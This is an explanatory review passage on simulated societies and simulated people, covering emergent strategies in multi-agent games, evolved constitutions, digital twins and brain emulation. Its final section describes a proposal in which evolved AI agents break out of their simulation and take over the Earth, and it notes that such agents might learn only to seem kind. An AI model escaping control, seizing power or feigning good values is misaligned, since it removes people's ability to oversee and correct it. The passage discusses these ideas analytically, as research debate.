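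The world was a walled area with movable boxes and ramps, which agents could lock in place. Hiders gained a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers' points were the reverse. Nobody rewarded the agents for using the objects, but six stages followed:

1. Seekers learned to chase, and hiders learned to run away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes.
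3. About 75 million games later, seekers moved ramps up to the shelters and climbed in.
4. Hiders learned to lock the ramps far away before they built a shelter.
5. After about 380 million games in all, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the shelter.
6. Hiders locked the boxes as well.

The researchers had expected the game to end with the ramps locked away. Riding a box worked because the program let agents push themselves even when they were off the ground. OpenAI said it had not known that its environment supported some of the strategies. The agents also found errors in the simulated physics. Hiders, for example, learned to force ramps out through the walls.

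Progress stopped once the hiders had locked everything. Baker and colleagues described the space of strategies as inherently bounded and did not expect further stages. The agents had learned new uses for boxes and ramps over hundreds of millions of games, but their world gave them no way to make a new kind of object.

Unlike animals, the agents in these fixed teams had no relatives. *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula* proposes giving agents genes and rewarding them for the survival of those genes, including copies in other agents. In two games based on the prisoner's dilemma, the agents' behaviour followed well-established biological principles. The paper's larger idea, that such rewards would start an arms race in a natural three-dimensional world, was still a hypothesis.

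### JaxLife and the simulated Earth

Lu and colleagues tried to build a world in which agents could make new things. They start from the bold claim that, because human intelligence evolved on Earth, a full-fidelity simulation of the planet's physics over billions of years could produce similarly capable beings.

The claim is reasonable if a computer can reproduce all the physics that matters, but it concerns only what could happen. Because of the observation selection effect, intelligence having evolved on Earth doesn't show how often such a simulation would succeed. Lu and colleagues accept that the full simulation would need more computation than anyone could carry out, so they ask what it can leave out.

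JaxLife leaves out nearly everything that came before humans. It has no chemistry and no evolving bodies, and its agents do not have to evolve eyes or muscle control. The researchers tried instead to provide the conditions for culture and technology, following anthropologists who think accumulated culture made humans different. Skipping the earlier steps saves a great deal of computation, but it assumes that advanced reasoning doesn't depend on them.

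The world is a grid of land whose cells produce energy at different rates. Each agent is a neural network that can eat, move, send messages, alter the land and reproduce. A child receives a copy of its parent's network with small random changes. The network's weights stay fixed during an agent's life, but its memory lets the agent respond differently to the same situation. Agents that are better at eating and reproducing leave more copies, without anyone scoring them.

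The world also contains robots, which use no energy and act several times for each turn an agent takes. Agents can reprogram them by sending messages. To show how useful the robots could be, Lu and colleagues programmed them by hand to fertilise land, carry agents and pass information along a chain. They also arranged robots to run Rule 110, which can carry out any computation by repeatedly applying a simple rule to a row of 0s and 1s. An unlimited JaxLife world could therefore contain any computer program, but this is little evidence that evolution would find one.

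The agents evolved something far more modest. In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the world at first looked random. Later, the agents created diagonal strips of productive land and travelled along them, while robots moved along the same strips and helped raise food production. Energy use rose sharply, then fell after the main strip, which the researchers call a bridge, collapsed. The agents' actions also became more sensitive to messages, but this does not show that the messages had a shared meaning.

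The run was very short by evolutionary standards. It lasted 65,536 steps, so 128 agents took at most 8.4 million turns between them. If each turn were a second, that would be 97 days of one animal's life. The agents' failure to develop mathematics or lasting technology is therefore weak evidence about what a much longer run might produce. The collapse is more worrying, because culture cannot accumulate if a population keeps losing its best inventions. Lu and colleagues suggest adding near-extinctions, which might encourage agents to store information for later generations.

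### Culture that accumulates

Much simpler agents can pass gains from one generation to the next. *Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in social navigators with imprecise memory* (Dalmaijer, 2022) simulates agents that fly home like pigeons. They fly in pairs, and after every 12 flights a newcomer replaces the more experienced agent. Each agent follows four rules: head roughly towards home, stay near the other agent, follow landmarks from the remembered route, and avoid sudden turns. The agents don't teach each other or judge whether a route is good.

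The newcomer benefits from its partner's memory, but its own ignorance of the route also helps. The experienced agent repeats the detours it remembers, while the newcomer has no old route to follow and is more likely to drift towards home. Because the two stay together, they fly a slightly straighter route, which the newcomer then remembers. When Dalmaijer removed either the memory or the tendency to stay together, nearly all the improvement between generations disappeared.

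The advantage was small when the agents had a good sense of direction. With the settings that gave the best final routes, the route home was about 6% longer than a straight line, nearly the same as for pairs that never changed partners. The gains between generations were much larger when the agents started out as poor navigators. In either case, the routes could not improve beyond a straight line, and the agents could never take on a new problem. Dalmaijer distinguishes this kind of culture, which improves the solution to one problem, from human culture, in which people also take on new ones.

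Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, examine what that would take. Their model has no individual agents. One string of bits stands for a society's technology and another for its needs and goals, and the society does well when the two match:

resources = needs × match − technology × (1 − match)

Here "needs" and "technology" are the lengths of the two strings. If both are 10 bits long and match by 80%, the society gains 8 units and loses 2, leaving 6. If both are 100 bits long with the same match, 60 are left. A society with larger needs therefore gains more, as long as its technology keeps up. If two strings of equal length match by 50%, the gains and losses cancel out.

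In each generation, the program proposes to add, remove or flip bits in either string. It accepts some changes only if they improve the match and others regardless, in proportions that vary between sets of runs. About 98% of all runs ended because the society ran out of resources. When most changes were random, technology and needs drifted apart. When selection was very strict, a simple technology usually fitted simple needs so well that neither grew, and both strings stayed at about 11 bits on average. Open-ended growth required strong selection on both strings and enough randomness to disturb them.

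The 98% figure includes many settings in which survival was almost impossible, so it is not an estimate of how many civilisations fail. Even in the best setting for long survival, though, only about 11% of runs lasted the full 10,000 generations. Unlimited growth was possible only because the formula makes longer needs worth more without limit. The finding that tools and goals had to change together seems the most likely to carry over to other worlds. In hide-and-seek, the uses of the tools changed, but the goal was always to see or avoid being seen.

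Language models can give agents many possible goals from the start. In *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin put 20 language-model agents on a 50-by-50 grid. The agents had to find food, lived for at most 100 steps and could reproduce, passing on a slightly altered personality. They could also leave texts that outlasted them and that others could read, edit or destroy. The researchers ran each version of the world five times.

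| Version of the world | Average length of run, in steps (maximum 3,000) | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main version: scarce food, memory of one step | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Memory of 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Memory of 20 steps and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents cannot read texts | 2,251 | 3.3 |

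Agents in the main version built on each other's texts, which Moltbook's agents had shown little sign of doing. In one example, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to a detailed plan for sharing energy. The longest chain of texts that each drew on an earlier one had an average length of 175 in the main version, compared with 102 when food was plentiful and memory long. But most texts contained nothing new, and only about 0.4% in the main version received a medium or high score for novelty. Another language model, Claude, assigned the scores.

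Culture also didn't seem to help these populations survive. They lasted longest when nobody could read, which the researchers suggest may be because the agents had less to think about. Agents told to be creative wrote a great deal, neglected to eat or reproduce, and soon died out. Five runs per version are too few for a firm comparison. But human culture spread largely because it helped people live, and natural selection would not favour it in a world where it was a burden.

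The agents' manifestos and shared guides are also less original than they look, because the language model behind the agents had been trained on human writing. *TerraLingua* shows that such agents can extend a culture for many of their short generations. Testing whether culture can start from nothing would require agents with no such training.

### Evolving the rules of a society

Programmers can also keep the agents the same and evolve the rules they live by. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, call their method Constitutional Evolution. Six language-model agents in two teams gather materials for building projects during 40 turns. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so an agent may gain by sabotaging a teammate. A constitution is a list of rules in plain English, and each one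 receives a stability score:

score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Productivity is how much of the project work the agents complete, survival is the share of agents alive at the end, and conflict measures attacks and thefts. Negative totals count as zero.

The search resembles AlphaEvolve's, except that the language model proposes changes to a constitution instead of a program. Three populations evolved separately and exchanged their best constitutions every five rounds. The search took 30 rounds and about 180 simulated games.

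| Constitution | Productivity | Actions spent on messages and gifts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage rivals and hoard materials | 26% | 10.2% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 62.2% | 0.249 |
| Rules written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 54.7% | 0.332 |
| Evolved rules | 91% | 0.9% | 0.556 |

The vague principles led agents to spend most of their turns talking. An agent carrying wood would announce where it had found the wood instead of delivering it. The most important evolved rule was to deposit needed materials at once. Because all agents followed the same clear rules, they could predict each other's behaviour and had little need for messages.

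The improvement from 0.249 to 0.556 was a less general success than it appears, because all of it came from higher productivity. The Overseer always eliminated four of the six agents, so survival could add at most 0.1 and no constitution could score above 0.6. The vague principles already avoided all conflict and earned that 0.1. No rule could prevent the eliminations, the most brutal feature of the society, because the Overseer was part of the world.

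The comparison with Claude was not quite fair either. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without giving the score. In that prompt, agents can carry one item at a time, while in the description of the game their capacity is unlimited. The language model in the evolutionary search, by contrast, received the score, productivity and conflict rate, along with a question about whether agents were wasting turns, which was a large hint towards the winning rule.

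The published rules of the game also don't fit the reported 91% completion. Allowing for eliminations, the agents have 180 turns in total, but the projects need 300 units of material. If agents gathered one unit per turn, as the paper says, they could not have completed 91% of the work. The actual program must have worked differently, although the ranking of the constitutions may still hold. The researchers did not test whether the evolved rules worked in another world.

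### Why the runs level off

Most of these worlds limited how far their agents could improve, however long the experiment ran. The pigeons could not improve on a straight line, the hiders ran out of objects to lock, and the evolved constitution reached 93% of the highest possible score. AlphaEvolve has a similar limit, because someone has to give it a new problem once it has solved the old one.

Other populations stop improving well before any such limit because they reach an equilibrium in which no small change helps. A strategy that requires several new abilities at once may then be almost impossible to find. If it takes ten correct actions in a row, with ten choices at each step, random behaviour would succeed once in ten billion attempts, and the learner would get no sign of progress until then. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm cannot strengthen a behaviour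 that never occurs. Competition can provide intermediate steps, as it did in hide-and-seek, but it can also lead to cycles like those in the cooperation games.

A population that exploits an error in the score or the simulated physics may also stop making useful progress, but programmers can't always tell which discoveries to count as errors. Baker and colleagues treated box riding as a new stage of strategy, even though it depended on an odd feature of the program, but they treated forcing ramps through walls as a fault. If programmers leave such oddities in, agents may become skilled at things that work only in the simulation, but removing them all may also remove routes to real inventions.

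More computation has helped some runs get as far as their worlds allowed. In hide-and-seek, training with small batches of experience per update never settled on successful strategies, while training with larger batches did. In JaxLife, 32 agents produced no meaningful patterns, and larger populations produced the strips of farmland. But with 256 agents, the population repeatedly exhausted its main source of food, the land tended to become less fertile, and messages had almost no effect on behaviour. JaxLife's results also vary greatly with the starting conditions, so comparing a few population sizes cannot establish a trend.

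Constitutional Evolution provides only slightly better evidence. Three searches with a single population reached best scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, while two searches with three populations reached 0.530 and 0.577. The three-population searches did better on average, but they also tested three times as many constitutions per round. Exchanging rules between populations may have helped, or the program may just have had more chances to find a good constitution.

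None of these experiments shows that more computation alone can keep invention from leveling off. The model by Winters and Charbonneau suggests when more computation might help. In it, a society with more resources can try more changes in each generation, much as a programmer with more computers can test more candidates. Growth sped up when selection acted strongly enough on both technology and needs, because each success provided resources for further attempts. When most changes were random, societies usually collapsed before they could benefit.

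## How simulated people differ from real people

Most of the agents in those worlds began with empty neural networks. Simulated people would begin with human language, knowledge and motives, so they could skip much of the slow start. But we could learn about human society from theirs only if they behaved like the people they represent.

Researchers have been simulating people since the 1950s. One early program simulated American presidential elections (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025, *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*). In *Generative Agents* (2023), language-model characters lived in a virtual town called Smallville, and 100 people compared the characters' interview answers with answers that a human had written for the same characters. This tested whether the characters were believable. A believable character may not predict what any real person will do, so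 later studies have compared each simulated person with an actual one.

### Four ways to build a simulated person

The simplest way to simulate a person is a prompted persona. A researcher gives a language model a short description, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio who votes Republican, and asks it to answer as that person would. The model fills in the rest from what it has learned about nurses, Ohio and Republicans.

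A digital twin uses far more information about one real person, such as the transcript of a long interview or answers to hundreds of survey questions. Twins usually share the same model and differ only in the text given to the model.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers train an existing language model further on records of what people chose in surveys or experiments, so that it better predicts human choices.

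Whole brain emulation would start from the brain instead of from behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably invent one. A true emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. By this definition, personas, digital twins and fine-tuned models are all simulations.

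### Interviews with 1,052 people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gives the best current figures for individuals, and the team has since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also took a personality test, played economic games for real money and answered the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. Two weeks later they did all three again.

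The researchers then gave the model different amounts of information about each person and asked it to predict that person's answers to 150 survey questions. They removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
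| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same, with a model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Normalised accuracy is the share of correct answers divided by 79.5%, the rate at which people repeated their own answers. The share is divided by this rate because no simulation can be expected to predict people better than they agree with themselves. An earlier version of the study reported a normalised accuracy of 85% for interviews, which readers can mistake for 85% of answers correct. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains the difference and notes that demographic details alone scored about 70% on the same scale.

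Normalising makes poor methods look good, since predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75%. A stricter test counts only the improvement over that score. People's own second answers improve on it by 20.2 percentage points. The interview and survey together improve on it by 13.5 points, two thirds as much, and demographic details by only 1.1 points.

The interview and survey didn't improve predictions in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions that used them were wrong by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for predictions from demographic details and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own second choices differed from their first by 0.21. The simulated players also stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most money. What people say about themselves seems to predict their survey answers much better than their choices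 about money. A simulated society would need to get both right, because its members would have to trade, share and sometimes cheat.

### Twins that are too much alike

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave both the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article. For each outcome, they measured whether people who gave higher answers had twins who also gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. Twins built from demographic details alone had a correlation of 0.15.

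The twins' answers matched people's with an average accuracy of 0.748 out of 1, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for a model given no information about the person. The personal information improved accuracy by only 0.014.

The difference from Park's results is probably due partly to the questions. The General Social Survey mostly covers settled opinions, while many of Peng's studies measured reactions to unfamiliar material. People may answer questions of the second kind less consistently, and Peng's correlation is not adjusted for this. The models also differed. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, but newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better in their tests.

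Simulated people varied less than real people in both studies. In Peng's study, the twins' answers were less spread out than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park's, simulations based on demographic details had 70% of the real spread, and those based on interviews and surveys had 87%. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), which simulated how trust and social networks develop, reports that its agents' responses had only one-twentieth of the variability of real populations.

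A narrower spread has the largest effect on how many unusual people there are. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve and an inventor or a tyrant has to be at least three standard deviations above the average for real people. About one real person in 740 meets that threshold. With 87% of the real spread, about one simulated person in 3,500 would meet it, and with 70%, about one in 110,000. A simulated village might therefore look normal, even if a simulated country had almost none of the inventors and tyrants who change real countries.

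Simulated people's opinions also fit together too neatly, whereas many real people hold unexpected combinations of opinions. In Park's simulations from demographic details, political ideology predicted people's other attitudes about twice as strongly as it really does. Using interviews and surveys removed about 60% of the excess. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), in a review of validation methods, describes another study that compared models' answers with those of 3,200 people from 16 identity groups. The study measured whether a model's answers were more like those of a group's own members or those of outsiders imagining them. It also measured how varied the answers were. Researchers call the loss of variety within a group "flattening".

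Simulations of everyday behaviour show a similar pattern. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) used records of what users did online and found that models drift towards a positive "average person" and lose rare and negative behaviour. This is desirable in a customer-service assistant but a serious fault in a simulated society, which would have too little crime and conflict for its police and courts to deal with.

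### Centaur and its critics

Fine-tuning on behaviour is a more direct way to make a model act like people. Binz and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *Centaur* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. They fine-tuned an open language model on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also generalised to experiments with a new cover story, altered rules or an entirely new subject.

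Critics dispute what this success means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's answers doesn't establish that a model works as a mind does, because a system that doesn't think could produce the same answers.

This objection doesn't matter if the goal is only to predict the next choice in a familiar experiment. It matters more in a long simulation, because a model that is right for the wrong reasons may fail when conditions change. Centaur's range is also narrower than the phrase "human cognition" suggests. About 44% of the experiments in Psych-101 ask people to maximise a reward, for instance by choosing between slot machines with different odds. Digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than those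 built on GPT-4.1, possibly because Centaur's underlying model is older and weaker.

Later projects have also fine-tuned models on social surveys and social media. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), another method, GeCCo, has a language model write a short program that describes how people decide. GeCCo matched or beat Centaur without fine-tuning. Researchers can also read and test the mechanism in a short program, which addresses part of the critics' complaint.

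### Predicting how a whole group will answer

Many uses need only the share of a group that will choose each answer. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 sets of human data, from moral dilemmas to economic choices, and tested 45 models on them. Their score is roughly

score = 100 × (1 − model's error ÷ error of an even split)

Suppose 70% of people would divert a runaway train and 30% would do nothing. A model that predicts an even split is wrong by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 58% and 42% is wrong by 12 points, which is 40% less, so it scores 40. The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8, and ten models did worse than an even split. Larger models did better, but letting a model reason for longer didn't help.

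Training a model to be a good assistant improved its predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where people disagree. An assistant should usually give the best answer, but a simulated population also has to give bad answers as often as real people do.

Newer models have smaller errors. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that, after seeing a few examples, Claude Opus 5.5 put only 3.3% of the answers to new survey questions in the wrong place. This figure can't be converted into a SimBench score because the questions differ. Predicting the differences between groups was harder. Claude got the direction of a difference right about 81% of the time, compared with 84% for the study's own, much smaller system. On another set of questions, using the national answer as the prediction for every group gave an error of 5.6%, and the study's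 system reduced that only to 4.5%.

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such errors will disappear as models grow. Predictions of opinions and most laboratory behaviour improved steadily with the computation used in training, but more slowly for populations that write little of the English-language web. Larger models were no better on some features of human choice, such as the tendency to avoid risk, even after fine-tuning on human data.

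### Why a larger simulated crowd does not help

When pollsters interview more people, random errors cancel out. Simulated people who all run on one model can share an error that doesn't cancel. If answers have a standard deviation of 1 and every simulated person leans the same way by *b*, the typical error of the average of *n* people is

√(*b*² + 1/*n*)

| Simulated people | Standard error from chance alone | Typical error with a shared bias of 0.3 |
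|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

A researcher who looked only at the standard error for 10,000 simulated people would think the average was accurate to within about 0.02, but it was wrong by 0.3.

A bias of that size is realistic. The average answers of Peng's twins differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues estimate that this is about as accurate as the average from ten real people, and adding a million twins wouldn't change it. In Park's study, the bias was 0.31 for simulations based on demographic details and 0.16 for those based on interviews and surveys. By the same reasoning, even the simulations with the smaller bias are only about as accurate as the average from 40 real people.

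Peng's twins were more likely than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, and they were more willing to accept hiring by algorithm. With these biases, a society of twins might run well under institutions that real people would exploit or reject. Using several models could cancel out biases that the models don't share, but companies train most models on much the same text.

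### Simulated groups over several rounds

Predicting one answer at a time doesn't show what happens when simulated people respond to each other. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of real and simulated conversations. It uses discussions among 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four, on statements such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Each person privately rated a statement on a six-point scale, talked to each of the other three in turn, then rated it again. The researchers made a simulated twin of each person in a test set of groups and had the twins hold the same discussions.

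The real discussions brought people slightly closer together, reducing the standard deviation of private opinions within a group by 0.10 points. Among simulated twins running on Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by 0.34 points. The twins moved too far towards whoever they were talking to. One person who distrusted the news media kept that opinion throughout, but that person's twin announced "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

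After fine-tuning on other groups' conversations, the fall was 0.06, slightly less than among people. But even the fine-tuned twins made larger errors when responding to other twins' messages than when responding to real people's. In discussions of less than half an hour, the twins' errors were already affecting what other twins said.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment in which people played many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, in two networks of about 600 players each. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of how often individual players cooperated.

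| Network | Cooperation: people | Cooperation: agents | Spread: people | Spread: agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Some players with many more neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |
| Grid, with neighbours reshuffled each round | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Unequal network, reshuffled each round | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 points | 8.9 points |

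Cooperation among the agents fell early and then settled, as it had among people. But the researchers had chosen this model, a version of Llama 4, from nine candidates because its overall level of cooperation on the grid was closest to people's, so some of the agreement was a result of that choice. The individual agents were too similar to one another in three of the four networks, and they reacted to their neighbours' choices differently from people. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random, the ups and downs in the two fixed networks became more lifelike, but the agents' decision rules still differed from people's.

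*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open models on five games with known human results. In one game, four players repeatedly decide how much of 20 points to put into a shared pot. People typically start at about half and give less as the rounds go on. Eight of the 11 models with usable results matched people in the first round, but none did at the end. Swapping the order in which the instructions listed two actions changed one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) notes that few studies check whether such changes alter their collective results.

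Other comparisons also gave mixed results. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) compared simulated and human players of Port of Mars, a group game about keeping a shared settlement alive. Simulated players with individualist values ranked about where their human counterparts did, but those with communitarian values scored far too low. For *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026), Cheng, Yang and colleagues filmed a shared office for a working week and simulated the five people who were there most. Adding statistics about real routines to the simulation brought the overall mix of activities closer to the recordings, but it also split the day into too many short activities and made each person's days too similar to one another.

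### How small errors build up

In a society that runs for centuries, each year's errors become part of the next year's starting conditions. Suppose the simulation adds a new error of *b* to some trait each year, such as how much people trust strangers, and a share *r* of the existing error carries over:

next year's error = *r* × this year's error + *b*

Suppose *b* is 0.01 standard deviations, too small for most of these studies to detect. If *r* is 0.9, because courts or customs tend to correct the error, the accumulated error levels off at 0.1 standard deviations. If *r* is 1, it reaches 1 after 100 years and 10 after 1,000. If *r* is 1.01, because distrust breeds more distrust, it reaches 1.7 after 100 years and 144 after 500. No real trait could move that far, so the simulation would have stopped resembling a human society long before year 500.

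Nobody has measured *r* for a simulated society, and it surely differs from trait to trait. Weather forecasters handle a similar problem by regularly feeding new observations into their models. This can't work for a simulated society that runs a thousand times faster than the real one, because real people would need centuries to supply the observations.

### Circumstances nobody has faced

Most of these tests use situations that people have already been in, often experiments described in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues found that the twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option, in a famous experiment but none in a newly designed one. The twins may have been repeating the published result rather than behaving like people.

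Bin Tareaf tested this by changing the rules of the ultimatum game. Normally one player offers a share of 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In the altered version, a player who rejects an offer gets 40 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 earns more than accepting it. Of the 12 models, only the one trained to reason step by step changed its cutoff to the right level. Two others moved their cutoffs part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction.

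This test has two weaknesses as evidence about simulated people. The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the best models of 2026 would probably do better. The study also compared the models' choices in the altered game with the most profitable choices, not with those of real people, who often reject offers they would profit from accepting. A model that always made the most profitable choice might therefore still be a poor copy of a person.

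Predicting change over decades is closer to what a simulated society would need. Ziems and colleagues asked models to predict Americans' answers to a 2019 survey from the same people's answers between 1986 and 2011. Accuracy improved more slowly with scale than it did for ordinary survey questions. The task was easy in one respect, because the models' training data could have included a great deal about life in 2019.

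A society running a thousand times faster than real time would be nearly three years ahead after one day and 27 years ahead after ten. Its members would soon have technologies and institutions that are not in their training data. An interview in 1990 could have revealed a lot about how someone used the telephone, but not how that person would behave with a smartphone. Similarly, the success of Claude Opus 5.5 on new survey questions is some reason to trust its answers to next month's survey, but little evidence of how people would behave after living with an unknown invention for 200 years.

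### How far brain emulation has come

An emulation could in principle handle such circumstances, because it would react for the same reasons as the original person. Building one requires a map of the brain's connections, recordings of how its neurons behave, and a program that combines the two. So far researchers have done parts of this for small animals.

Mapping has advanced fastest. Researchers have complete maps of several fruit-fly brains. IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that the Janelia Research Campus and Google finished one of a male fly, with more than 300 million connections, in September 2026. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6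 trillion. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the same researchers, describes a way to map a mouse's 70 million neurons for about $100 million, or $1.40 each. A human brain would then cost about $120 billion, if the method worked equally well on much larger brains.

Recording neurons' activity is further behind than mapping their connections. By 2025, nobody had recorded every electrical pulse from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. A map shows which neurons connect but leaves much of what they do uncertain, and researchers can't yet infer the rest from the map alone.

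In March 2026, Eon Systems demonstrated a copy of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, that controlled a simulated body. The simulated fly walked, turned and groomed itself. But according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), it can't form memories, because its experiences don't change the connections between its neurons. Simulated people with this limitation could not learn from one another, so their society would have no culture.

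Larger brain models copy less of any particular brain. A simulation of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. Researchers built it from databases of mouse cells and connections, not from a scan of one mouse. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, which it plans to train on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Imaging from outside the skull can't distinguish single neurons, so the result would be a simulation by Zanichelli's definition.

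According to the Asimov Press essay, the first human brain could run on a computer within the next few decades. Faithful copies would remove several of the differences between simulated and real people. Copies of different people would vary as much as the originals, and they would have human limits instead of a language model's knowledge and good manners. But all the copies could share a bias if the program left out the same hormone or type of cell, and nobody yet knows which details matter. Errors in the simulated world around them would also still build up.

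An emulated person would also be hard to check against the original. Park's participants could answer the same questions again two weeks later, but current methods of mapping a brain in enough detail require cutting it into thin slices after death. Researchers could compare the emulation with records made while the person was alive, but they couldn't ask the original what he or she would have done next.

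## Whether an evolved society would share human values

A faithful copy of a person would start with that person's values. Minds that evolved from nothing inside a computer would instead want whatever had helped their ancestors survive there, or something connected to it, sometimes very loosely. For example, natural selection favoured people who had children, yet people invented contraception. A few researchers have nevertheless worked out how an evolved mind might come to share human values.

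### Kwa's plan for a successor species

Kwa wrote *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* for people who think that alignment will probably fail. Developers would recreate the conditions in which human values arose and let the resulting species take over. The plan has five steps:

1. Find the features of human evolution that mattered for human values. One might be that people can learn what others are thinking by asking them.
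2. If alignment looks hopeless, design a series of training environments that include as many of these features as possible.
3. If further evidence confirms that it is hopeless, run the training.
4. As the agents approach human ability, breed or modify them to bring their values slightly closer to ours.
5. Let them become superintelligent, break out of the simulation and take over the Earth before anyone builds an AI with worse aims.

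The last step makes sense only as a backup, when the likely alternative is an AI with more or less random goals. Kwa's ideal outcome is "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Kwa had heard staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, guess that an AI with the values of elephants, or of aliens that evolved in surroundings like ours, might be about half as good as the ideal.

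If ordinary alignment has a 10% chance of complete success, and the successor plan would achieve half as much value, the plan needs more than a 20% chance of working to be the better bet. Kwa lists six conditions for it to work. The aliens' values must be close enough to ours, the plan must be easier than alignment, and the training must actually produce those values. The plan must also not require too many resources, the agents must not build a worse AI, and the work must not give anyone dangerous new abilities. If each condition independently had a 75% chance of holding, all six would hold only 18% of the time. Kwa estimated the plan's chance of working at under 20% after about 25 hours of thought, and published it mostly so that others could look for better versions.

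Cost is a particular weakness, because a developer who ignored human values could build an AI for less. A full rerun is estimated to cost about 15 orders of magnitude more than today's training runs. Kwa thinks developers might accept a threefold increase but might not accept a thousandfold one, so nearly all of the original process would have to be cut. Kwa hopes that values might settle early, so that developers could evolve agents as clever as elephants and then use ordinary reinforcement learning. But the same value can lead to very different behaviour in a more powerful mind. For example, a superintelligence that wanted to keep its herd close could fence the herd in, whereas an elephant can only follow it around.

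If the breeders in step 4 kept the best of 1,024 agents in each generation, every round would supply up to 10 bits of selection, and a hundred rounds up to 1,000. Kwa compares this with the selection that turned wolves into dogs, and thinks it could be enough unless humanlike values are extremely rare among the agents. But breeders can select only for what they observe, so they might get agents that are good at seeming kind. Kwa expects little deception if the breeding is brief and ends before the agents surpass humans.

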